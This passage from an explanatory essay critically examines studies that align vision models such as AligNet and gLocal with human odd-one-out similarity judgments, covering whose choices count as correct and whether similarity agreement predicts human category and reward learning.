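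| ViT-B | 46.0% | 53.9% |
| ViT-B after AligNet | 58.5% | 67.2% |

The centre image adds between 7 and 10 points, but it is less certain that the gain comes from a change in how similar the other images are to each other. Participants were asked only which two images were most like the centre, not whether those two were like each other. Born and colleagues acknowledge that their triplets assume the two are alike.

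A model that is given the centre image could therefore do well with a simpler rule, which is to choose the image least like the centre as the odd one out. The formula allows this because, if A_c compares images only along the direction of the centre image's vector, the similarity of two images becomes the product of their similarities to the centre. Suppose the centre shows a deer, and its similarity is 0.6 to a dog, 0.5 to a horse-drawn cart and 0.1 to a canoe. The products are 0.30 for the dog and the cart, 0.06 for the dog and the canoe, and 0.05 for the cart and the canoe, so the canoe is the odd one out. Testing this rule by itself would show how much of the gain requires anything more, but Born and colleagues don't report that comparison.

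### Whose choices count?

Calling a model's choice wrong because it differs from people's also assumes that people would mostly choose alike. Muttenthaler and colleagues say their work leaves open how choices vary systematically between individuals and between cultures. Their participants were 18 to 50 years old and fluent in English. The team excluded colour-blind people, who may well give colour less weight. The objects in THINGS come from American English nouns. Each triplet has only one answer, so we can't tell from the data whether two people differ consistently.

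Because of a server fault, 25 participants in Levels received the same 330 triplets as another participant. Comparing their answers could show how often two people agree over a whole session, and whether some people lean towards appearance throughout.

There is some evidence of common ground among people, since all 49 who rated the disagreements between an AligNet model and its control sided with the AligNet model overall. But they judged by meaning alone, which removes one of the main ways people might differ.

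An odd-one-out task suits comparisons between cultures because it needs few words. In 2006 Stanislas Dehaene and three colleagues designed one for people without schooling in geometry. Five of its six images share a geometrical property, such as a kind of symmetry, and the sixth lacks it. Researchers have since compared models with Western and non-Western adults and children on this task. The property fixes the correct answer, so the task tests whether people notice the property, not which of several similarities they prefer. To compare how people from different cultures judge the fox, the starfish and the cat, researchers would need a task with no fixed correct answer.

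Even if everyone chose the same odd one out, that wouldn't make them right. Muttenthaler and colleagues describe human judgment as full of flaws and contradictions, and warn that "perfect alignment to human performance may not always be desirable". If most people paired a dolphin with a shark and left out a cow, a model that paired the dolphin with the cow would be marked wrong, even though dolphins and cows are both mammals. Training the model on human choices would teach it to pair the dolphin with the shark instead.

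Muttenthaler and colleagues suggest that future work could try to learn from human knowledge without its imperfections. Odd-one-out choices alone aren't enough for this, because researchers can't tell from them which reflect knowledge and which are mistakes. They would need a separate standard, such as a biological classification or the known objects in MOCHI.

### Do similarity judgments predict anything else?

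Agreement on odd-one-out choices would matter more if it also predicted how people behave in other tasks. *Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks* (Demircan, Saanum and colleagues, 2023) tested this with two kinds of learning.

In the first experiment, 91 people gave pictures of objects to one of two dinosaurs. Depending on the version, one dinosaur wanted metallic things, food or animals, and the other wanted everything else. Participants had to work out the rule from feedback over 120 trials. In the second experiment, 82 people repeatedly chose between two pictures, and the points they earned depended on the same properties. No picture appeared twice, so participants couldn't succeed by memorising answers.

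Demircan and colleagues then trained a simple linear predictor on the representations of each of 86 models. The predictor received only the pictures and feedback from earlier trials, and they measured how well its estimates matched the participant's next choice. Nearly all models did better than chance. CLIP models took the top seven places in the category experiment and the top six in the reward experiment.

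Models that agreed with people more on THINGS triplets also tended to predict people's learning better. The rank correlation was 0.54, or 0.61 when the odd-one-out scores came from fitted representations. Some of this correlation is expected, because the experiments used THINGS pictures and the researchers derived the rules about metal, food and animals from the same odd-one-out choices. On a separate set of similarity judgments, which is a cleaner test, the correlation was 0.45. Similarity judgments therefore seem to be related to learning, but they leave a good deal of it unexplained.

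Larger models and models trained on more images also predicted people's choices better, with correlations of 0.48 and 0.52. Either model size or the number of training images could make a model's similarities more human and also improve its predictions, so the correlation doesn't show that more human similarities make a model a better guide to human learning.

Models adjusted to people provide a more direct test, and the adjustments mostly did not help. DreamSim, which learned from human similarity judgments, predicted people's learning worse than the unadjusted versions of the same models. So did Harmonization, which trains models to rely on the parts of an image that people find informative. The gLocal transformation improved the predictions for only two of seven models, even though learning from THINGS choices gave it an advantage in this test.

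Demircan and colleagues found similar evidence when they compared models of the same sizes, trained on the same dataset with either the CLIP or the SimCLR objective. The SimCLR representations were closer to the human-derived properties behind the experiments, but the CLIP models predicted people's choices better.

These tests didn't include AligNet, which changes a model more thoroughly than gLocal does. AligNet's gains in one-shot classification show that a model can learn a category from fewer examples, but not that it makes the same choices as people while learning. Running both learning experiments on the AligNet models and their base versions would test this directly.
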